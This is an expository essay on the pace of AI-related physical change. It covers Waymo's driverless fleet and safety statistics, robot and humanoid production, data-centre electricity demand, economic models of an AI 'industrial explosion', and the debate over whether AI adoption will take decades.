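The desert course of 2005 had none of the pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights found on city streets. City streets also have hazards that any one car rarely meets, such as a mattress falling off a lorry. If one such hazard turns up once in a million miles, ten test cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would meet it about once every two years. Waymo's Californian fleet, which drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, would meet it about 11 times a month. Developers can simulate the hazards they have thought of, but they discover the others slowly until they have a large fleet on the road.

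Waymo's cars still need human help in confusing situations. Its remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in that quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same in the previous quarter, so remote work is growing in step with the driving. The service also shrank for a while in 2026. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and its California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August before the September record.

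Proving that a car is safe takes even more driving than making it safe, because human drivers seldom kill anyone in a given number of miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human one:

miles needed = ln(20) / (human deaths per mile)

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo passed it only in 2026, and any death along the way raises the number of miles required. Changing the software also weakens the evidence, because an earlier version drove the early miles.

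Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury per mile than human drivers. There were still so few of these crashes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

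California's figures have the advantage that a regulator collects and publishes them. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. In the previous quarter it reported 291 collisions over fewer miles. The state counts any contact, however light, so these rates can't be compared with police records of human crashes, which leave out most scrapes.

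Permit requirements delayed driverless taxis by years in some places. California allowed Waymo to test cars without a driver inside in October 2018 but did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened there almost three years earlier. Regulators can also take permission away. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits the same month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later.

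Each new city also needs preparation. Waymo's staff first drive around it to make a detailed map, then test the cars there before letting in the public. The process now goes much faster than it did at first. In Phoenix, three and a half years passed between the first invited passengers, who rode with a safety driver, and a driverless service open to everyone. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo began admitting people from a waiting list at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and anyone there could hail a car from 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month, the company added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

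Money may now limit Waymo's expansion more than mapping does. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division contains other young businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Waymo also raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. It has to pay for cars, depots and cleaning before a city brings in any fares. In California, 47.9% of its miles had no passenger aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing for new areas.

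Driverless cars therefore advanced at two very different speeds. The first public service came fifteen years after the first working demonstration, a longer wait than many people had predicted. Once its service worked in five metropolitan areas, at the end of 2025, Waymo tripled the number of cities in ten months. A forecast based only on the first period would have badly underestimated the speed of the second.

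### Five million industrial robots

In 1961, General Motors put the first industrial robot to work stacking hot metal parts in New Jersey. Its maker, Unimation, spent $65,000 to build it and sold it for $18,000, according to *robot history*, a timeline by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association.

The table gives the number of robots in operation since then. The 1973 and 2005 figures come from Wallén (2008), *The history of the industrial robot*, and the 1999 figure comes from *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001). The last two come from IFR (2020) and IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The doubling times are calculated from the totals.

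| Year | Robots in operation | Doubling time since the previous row (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1 | – |
| 1973 | 3,000 | 1.0 |
| 1999 | 743,000 | 3.3 |
| 2005 | 923,000 | 19 |
| 2019 | 2.7 million | 9 |
| 2025 | 5.0 million | 7 |

These totals are estimates. For every country except Japan, the IFR adds up the robots installed over the past 12 years and assumes that each one stops working after exactly 12 years (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022, *Tracking the Rise of Robots*). Countries have also defined robots differently, and Japan used to include much simpler machines.

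The initial doubling time of one year is not very informative because the count starts from a single machine. Unimation made no profit until 1975. Sales then grew by more than 30% a year in the late 1970s. *From the Unimate to the Delta robot* (Gasparetto and Scalera) attributes this growth to microprocessors and to the oil crisis, which led companies to look for more efficient ways to produce. By the early 1980s many people expected factories with hardly any workers.

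Robot sales stalled in the 1990s. They fell from 81,000 in 1990 to about 54,000 in 1993, recovered to 85,000 in 1997 and dropped again to 71,000 in 1998, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*. Yet the price of a robot of the same quality fell by four fifths between 1990 and 1999. Most of the fall in sales in the early 1990s came from Japan, where the economy was weak, but the cost of installation was a more lasting obstacle. A robot needs tools, safety fences, software and engineers to fit it into a production line. The robot itself makes up only about a third of the cost of the whole system, so cutting its price by four fifths cuts the total by only about 27%. Wallén notes that designing the system often cost more than employing a worker, except for simple jobs such as spot welding and spray painting.

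AI could reduce these costs if a robot could learn a job from a few demonstrations instead of weeks of programming. The IFR reports that easier programming is already opening up new uses, but it forecasts only modest growth. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the IFR expects 806,000 in 2029, an increase of 7% to 8% a year. The IFR classifies robots by country, industry and task, so its statistics don't show how many of the five million use AI.

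### Robots produced in 2025

Production of newer kinds of robot is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates how many of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly yearly production has been doubling since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
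| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would pass 60 million a year in 2031. Epoch AI itself warns against relying on that trend. Going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand takes only a few workshops and some investors' money, as it did with the first American cars. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity rather than for work.

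The IFR's first count of humanoids supports this caution. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, less than half of Epoch AI's production figure. The count excludes consumer and military models, according to Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), and robots 140 cm or shorter, according to the IFR announcement carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Many of the 7,000 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to collect AI training data. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, had at most a few dozen in any plant.

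Four-legged robots are a better guide to demand because security firms and industrial inspectors use them for actual work. Chinese makers charge over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments vary with how much weight forecasters give to the recent trend. Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, doubling about every 13 months. If they instead kept doubling every six months, as they have recently, they would reach 16 million in 2030.

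A shortage of parts would keep production below the faster forecast long before then unless suppliers expanded. A humanoid needs a reducer, a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force, at each main joint. The typical design Epoch AI describes uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. Epoch AI expects suppliers to make four times as many by 2030 on current plans, and considers a 10-fold to 30-fold increase plausible if demand suddenly surged.

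New factories also take time to build: 6 to 9 months in China when money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks makers could clearly reach 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. However, planned capacity is poor evidence of output. RoboFab, a plant that the company Agility built to make 10,000 humanoids a year, makes between 150 and 500.

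Robots of more ordinary kinds are already in commercial use. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and nearly half of those move goods around warehouses and other sites. In the United States, renting such robots is now more common than buying them. Renting should help small firms, which avoided steam engines partly because of their fixed cost.

### What the robots can do

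Recent tests suggest that robots are becoming useful for narrow jobs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced new AI models for robots in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running these models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the robot handled real parts in a real plant.

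It is still a proof of concept, and a factory needs fewer failures. If a robot handles one part a minute and fails 4% of the time, somebody has to step in more than twice an hour. A robot that completes each step 96% of the time will finish a ten-step job only 66% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its own mistakes. At 99.9% per step, it would finish 99% of the time.

General-purpose language models can control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Chatbots already in use can therefore supply some of the skill a robot needs, which could make new machines much cheaper to program. A simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery packaging and people walking past, so the success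 rate in a warehouse would probably be lower.

Outside such tests, people still operate many humanoids remotely. LiveNews.co.nz lists safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case as the main obstacles to wider use. The business case is the hardest of these to judge from a demonstration, because a humanoid has to be a better choice than both a human worker and a cheaper wheeled robot or fixed arm that could do the same job.

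### Data centres and the wait for power

There is hardly any doubt that data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run, work and are in demand. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, under 2% of the world's total, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). At that rate, their electricity use would double in just under five years. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours.

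An ordinary data centre takes two or three years to build. xAI had its first one in Memphis, Tennessee, running in 122 days in 2024, by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines for power. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), so a finished data centre may have to wait for electricity. The same report found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

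In its November projection, the IEA lists delays in grid connections among the limits on growth, along with shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging, the process that joins chips into a working unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now supply, and they will not build all of them. Some developers have probably applied in several places for a single project, so the queue overstates demand. Even so, data centres are in much the same position as American farms in the 1930s, whose owners could buy electric motors long before their farms were connected to the grid.

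## Models of an economy in which machines build machines

In every surge described so far, people built the machines. Wartime aircraft makers could expand only by hiring hundreds of thousands of workers, so the supply of workers limited their growth. Some researchers argue that AI could remove this limit. If robots can make robots, factories and power stations, each year's output adds to what the economy can produce the next year, and the economy could grow far faster than at any time in the historical record. They call this an industrial explosion.

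### Growth that feeds itself

Suppose machines worth 100 make new machines worth 80 in a year, while machines worth 10 wear out. The stock grows by 70%, to 170. At that rate, its doubling time is ln(2)/ln(1.7), or about 1.3 years, and after five years it is worth about 1,420. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, instead of at the end of the year, the doubling time is ln(2)/0.7, or about one year. Binder's growth rates use this continuous version.

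Now suppose every machine needs an operator, and there are only enough operators for machines worth 100. Any extra machines would stand idle, so it makes sense to build only the 10 that replace worn-out ones. Rich economies are in roughly this position. According to Binder, they consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces old capital.

Economists often write the same idea as a formula:

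output = A × machines^α × labour^(1 - α)

Here A stands for technology, and α is usually estimated from the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts that share at around a quarter, so doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 19%. If machines can do all the work, labour drops out of the equation, α becomes 1, and doubling the machines doubles output.

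The economist Samuel Hammond objects in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that this result depends on α being exactly 1. With any lower value, each added machine contributes less than the last, and growth eventually slows. But the slowdown can be gradual. If α is 0.9, a tenfold increase in machines reduces what each one produces by only about a fifth. The more practical question is which inputs the machines could not make more of, such as ore, land or skills that only people have.

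### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI can do people's cognitive work but robots are scarce, so AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones. The AI would advise them as they worked and use the recordings to reorganise whole factories.

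| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess about how many office workers would switch |

The product is 12, rounded to 10. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that output could rise this much within a few years.

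Studies have found productivity gaps between workers and between firms, but the idea that AI could bring everyone else up to the level of the best is a guess. The two gaps may also overlap, since some firms are productive because they hire good workers. No data support the third multiplier. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there may be too few office workers to switch to manual work.

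In the third part of a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a much smaller gain for firms. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only a third of the spread between plants to things AI could change, such as management. If the multiplier for firms were 1.2 instead of 3, the total would be about 5. Making ten times as many goods would also take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, which better advice alone can't supply. A tenfold gain within a few years therefore looks too high.

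In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories can then make all its own parts, though no single robot copies itself. *Toward deep automation* describes production lines of simple devices that each make one motion, so the machines needn't look like people. If such a device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, the same money buys a thousand times as much output.

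One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the doubling time for this stage starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its physical capital. At that rate, factories take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI management makes factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. They expect round-the-clock operation to make up for the cost of the robots.

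The other estimate starts from the price of a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as well does work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to account for building new factories quickly. They then halve that range on the assumption that AI replaces the engineers and managers who now account for much of a robot's cost.

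The figures for wages and capital come from data, but the productivity gain from AI management, the robot's superior skill and the final halving are guesses. The robot calculation also uses today's wages to value work, and those would probably fall once there were millions of robots. Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

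The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Small things take less time to make, so these machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence is mainly an analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies eat food that other organisms have made, and they can't build industrial plants such as steel mills.

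### Binder's input-output estimate

Binder uses government data on individual industries instead of a few overall ratios. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies it to the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. The calculation has four steps:

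1. List what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of output. For a carmaker, this includes steel, electronics and electricity.
2. Add the buildings and equipment that the industry needs, and the share of them that wears out each year.
3. Remove wages, and add the robots and computing that replace the workers. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, and that $425,000 of data-centre capital provides the computing to replace 130.
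4. Find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow at the same rate, with nothing left over for consumers.

For each product, the growth rate has to satisfy this condition:

output = amount used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital

In the toy economy, machines worth 100 produce goods worth 160 a year and use up 80 worth of those goods as materials and parts. Wear takes another 10, so the growth rate is (160 - 80 - 10)/100, or 70%. A real economy has one such equation for every product, and a surplus of steel can't make up for a shortage of machine tools. Solving these equations together gives the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, which is the fastest rate the economy can sustain without changing its production methods.

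The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that robots and computing are free only in the first row.

| Assumption | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| They cost what Binder assumes | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
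| Equipment takes 1 month to enter use, and structures take 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume about half of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Yearly doubling therefore requires factories that run day and night and owners who reinvest nearly everything. Even the slowest case, three years, is far shorter than the decades physical output takes to double today. Results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour, the doubling time ranges from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable.

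The prices of robots and computing are the least certain inputs. Binder relies on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the highest plausible value is 10,000 times the lowest. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of replacing workers would make little difference to growth. In the technical series, however, that increase lengthens the doubling time with round-the-clock operation from about 11 months to 18.

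Different production methods could speed up growth. Binder finds that America's von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms replaced workers with expensive machinery. With cheap robot labour, a 1947-style steel mill with many workers and little equipment could again be the better choice. Combining older methods with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and better management might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

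No existing economy could grow this fast immediately. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to about 7%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long the change would take if nobody's consumption fell. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If half of output is reinvested and construction delays average six months, utilities double their output in 4.3 years and double it again 2.3 years later. Real economies would probably take longer, because the calculation starts with full automation and assumes a planner who always chooses the best investment.

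### Building the first robots under human management

Epoch AI gives lead times for new factories of 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. These apply to the period before robots can build robots, when ordinary engineers and managers run the plants. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Most of the difficulty lies in installing and testing the production line.

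Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space. Epoch AI estimates that building the factories would take 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. A large economy could find that many workers, so the supply of parts is more likely to limit production.

The supply of gear reducers currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. With enough reducers, the next limit would be torque sensors, at 1.25 million robots, and then servo motors, at about 4.5 million. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would lower the reducer limit to about 170,000. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so suppliers could expand quickly.

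If demand for humanoid robots surges at the end of 2027, Epoch AI considers it plausible that manufacturers will be making 5 million to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. This range assumes that they spend much of 2028 building factories. It leaves out any help from the new robots, which could speed up later construction.

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. Binder considers this broadly comparable with Epoch AI's result, but Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole world and Binder's only the United States. Binder also models robot manufacturing as a blend of existing industries, such as machinery and electronics, so a shortage of one part can't slow production. Epoch AI's figures are therefore the better guide to the first few years.

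### Mines, land and permits

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note predicted that raw material prices would soar as soon as robot factories started buying. Francis Fukuyama argues in Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that at 10% annual growth, China, America and Europe would soon run out of almost everything. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and got better at mining. However, that record comes from slower growth, since no large economy has ever doubled every year.

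Binder answers with estimates for each metal. Copper is probably the tightest constraint. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. The average ore contained 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and poorer ore means digging and crushing more rock. Binder estimates that each tonne of copper would require 1.4 times as much mining capital as today in an economy twice the size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. But mining is only about 1% of output, so poorer metal ores would reduce yearly growth by 2 percentage points over the first several doublings. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

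These figures reflect the cost of mining better than the time it takes. In the main estimate, Binder assumes the same six-month delay for a new mine as for any other structure.

Factories need little land (Epoch AI's 110 million square feet is only about four square miles), but solar power needs much more. Solar panels on about 0.3% of the world's land could supply today's world energy use, based on figures in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Energy use could double eight times before the panels covered all the land. At one doubling a year, solar-powered growth would run out of land in less than a decade.

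Permits could slow it much sooner. Binder's fastest scenarios allow no time for permits. In the first part of the series, raising the average delay for structures from zero to two years lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years. Binder argues that if one American state blocks robot factories, builders will move to the next. Relocating is easier for a factory than for a power line, which has to cross particular places to be useful.

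### Energy for building power stations

Solar panels also take energy to make. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than this limit:

maximum growth rate = 1 / payback time

Binder estimates that solar power has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting everything the industry needs to replace itself. Even if everything else were free, growth therefore couldn't exceed 64% a year, so doubling would take at least 1.1 years.

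Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while. But Binder calculates that there is too little oil to build much more than twice today's capital stock with current methods, and burning enough coal would be disastrous for the climate. With solar panels, four hours of battery storage and the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* who objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, so a dependable solar grid would probably slow growth further.

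Binder suggests making shorter-lived solar panels. A typical panel lasts 25 years, but in an economy that doubles every few months, its later years contribute almost nothing to growth. Panels and equipment designed to last one year would need much less material. In theory, such a system could generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 km of power lines. The system depends on perovskite tandem solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. Physics may therefore allow much faster growth than today's solar industry could support.

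### Missing practical knowledge

Much of what skilled workers know isn't written in any manual. Dan Wang, in *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, argues that this knowledge disappears when factories close. American Affairs' *The Long March of Process*, a review of Brian Potter's book on efficiency, says that moving a production method to another plant can be slow and expensive because workers have to adapt it. The review also says that General Motors pursued full automation in the 1980s, while Toyota got better results with less advanced technology and more human involvement.

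Binder's estimate requires no new inventions, but it assumes that existing methods will work in thousands of new plants. AI could help by learning from recordings of skilled workers and passing what it learns to every plant at once, which no human expert can do. It would have a harder time with skills that depend on touch, or with faults that appear only when a new production line starts up.

Some tasks might be impossible to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines growth when certain physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that output can't keep rising unless more of them are done or each one yields more. If machines can't do those tasks, or can do them only at great expense, human labour remains necessary. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold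 before labour ran short. But this works only if they can learn the task, and a former cashier can't quickly learn to maintain chip-making machines.

Computer chips are the hardest case. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* examines whether chip factories would multiply faster even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they make up a small share of the capital required, but acknowledges not having studied them in detail. However, even a cheap part can stop production if nobody can make enough of it.

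### Who would buy the output?

Hammond argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outpace consumption and profits would collapse. The result would resemble China's ghost cities, where developers built more than they could sell. A reader of Binder's series raised a similar objection, asking who would buy a car every other day.

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore absorb at least three doublings of output if people had the money. If robots took most jobs, many households would lose the wages they now spend, and demand would depend more on government payments and on spending by the owners of the machines.

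Investment needs funding as well as customers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point when savings from capital and AI labour cover all the investment that further automation needs. Before that point, automation also depends on other savings, including savings from wages, which automation may reduce.

Another reader replied that an arms race has no natural limit, so governments could buy the output even if households didn't. That is possible, but continued growth would then depend on military rivalry. Weak demand seems more likely to stop the later doublings than the first few, when robots, power stations and housing would still be scarce.

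### Political refusal

Governments could also restrict the robots. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not prevent one, because countries that allowed one would soon outproduce the rest. If two equal economies could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one consumed half its output instead of reinvesting it, the other would produce more than twice as much after two years.

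Rivalry doesn't always have that effect. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors while France was building its own. Robots would bring much larger economic and military gains than reactors did, so countries would feel more pressure to copy each other. But countries that make essential parts, such as advanced chips, could slow everyone else by refusing to sell them.

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Input-output tables contain no information about what voters will accept. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as robot makers outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Governments would therefore have to defend the robots while robot production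 was making ordinary goods more expensive.

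## Arguments over whether past speeds apply to AI

Machines that build machines would transform the economy only as fast as firms and governments put them to work, and buyers often took decades to adopt earlier machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, treats how quickly AI would spread through the economy as one of three questions that divide AI forecasters. The other two are whether today's methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and how quickly AI would improve after that. A forecaster can expect AGI within a few years and still expect the economy to change slowly. Sarma and colleagues call people with this view economic skeptics, and say they expect economic transformation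 in the 2040s or later.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

The best-known economic skeptics are Narayanan and Kapoor, who placed AI's transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" in an April 2025 essay. Their first premise is that a technology has effects when people deploy it, not when its inventors show what it can do. For example, an AI model that can plan a warehouse saves no work until a warehouse uses the plan.

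The second premise is that people can deploy powerful technologies only slowly. Steve Newman sets out the reasons in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay:

- **Safety.** A tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.
- **Learning in use.** The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars took two decades, because engineers had to try each version carefully on real roads before they could improve it. Much of what a workforce knows is also unwritten, so AI can't learn it by reading.
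- **Organisations.** Firms have to change their procedures, and governments their laws. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of failing to modernise it is obvious.

The third premise is that AI faces the same limits as earlier technologies. Most critics accept at least part of the first two premises and dispute this one.

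Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in September 2025, in AI as Normal Technology. They don't expect AI's capabilities to stop improving, so a breakthrough tomorrow would not contradict their position. They also don't think that AI able to improve itself would escape the limits, because most of the limits lie outside the AI. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts improving itself. In May 2026, they added that the argument about slow adoption covers economic effects and not misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt.

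Their forecast is also partly a recommendation. They think people should keep control of AI and limit its use in dangerous settings, so their forecast includes some delay that they hope governments and firms will choose. They describe decades as their median outcome but don't give probabilities.

The safety premise is strongest where mistakes harm the public, as in hospitals and on roads. A robot that stacks boxes behind a fence can learn from mistakes that do little harm, so it could improve much faster than a driverless car.

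### Can AI remove its own barriers?

AI might spread faster than earlier machines because it could do much of the redesign, training and paperwork that delayed them. An electric motor, for example, couldn't redesign the factory that bought it. According to Sarma and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that highly capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, adds that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

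Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the parts of a job that AI can take over seldom cause the delay, because earlier software has already made them faster. Suppose a factory needs 24 months to install a robot line, with 9 spent on design, programming and paperwork, and 15 on official review, delivery, building work and trial runs. If AI does the first group of tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 0.9 + 15 months, or about 16, and even with infinitely fast AI it would still take 15.

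The electrification records support this answer, since reorganising factories probably added less to the delay than missing power lines or old equipment did. Reorganisation had more effect on how much factories gained, so AI that plans layouts well might increase the gains from new machines without speeding their adoption much. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) objects more broadly to writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes institutions will stop being an obstacle, though AI could still shorten the time firms spend dealing with them.

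**An AI worker might fit an existing job.** AI Futures Project argues that people can use AI much as a lawyer uses a paralegal, without reorganizing their work around it. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions arranging it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two studies probably differ so widely mainly because they used different questions and samples, so neither figure is enough to determine how deeply doctors rely on AI.

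Inventions that suited existing physical work have not always spread quickly. A steam engine could turn the same millstones as a waterwheel, yet many millers kept their waterwheels because they had already paid for the dam. An employer who replaces hired labour with a robot gives up no such investment, because wages are a running cost. If employers can also rent the robots, adoption will probably be faster than it was for steam.

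**Improvements could reach every copy at once.** The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cited by Newman, imagines a company making a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. If a copy in one factory learned to fix a fault, the copies in every other factory could learn the fix the same day. But the copies would lack local knowledge, such as which supplier's parts tend to jam, and each would need a body to do manual work. A bad update would also reach every machine at once, which gives regulators a reason to insist on testing each update.

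Waymo's record fits both sides of this argument, since copying a working driver to new cities was much faster than producing one.

AI Futures Project thinks developing a self-driving system could become faster too. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so it sees no reason why AI must always need decades of road data. This is a good argument about learning, but a system that learned quickly would still have to be proven safe. Examiners can license a teenager after a short test because they know how people in general drive, and they have no such record for a new kind of driver.

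**Slow adopters might lose to faster rivals.** AI Futures Project criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for studying cautious adopters. Their essay draws on about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, most of which still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. Newman suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete everyone else.

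Earlier technologies spread among rivals too. In the interview *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that revolutionary advances often took four or five decades to diffuse through society. According to Sarma and colleagues, Ding also argues that power shifted towards the countries best able to spread a technology, which were not always the ones that invented it. Rivalry rewards fast adopters, but slow ones still need engineers, power lines and money to catch up. In 1929, for example, Massachusetts cotton mills still lagged behind their North Carolina competitors in switching to purchased electricity.

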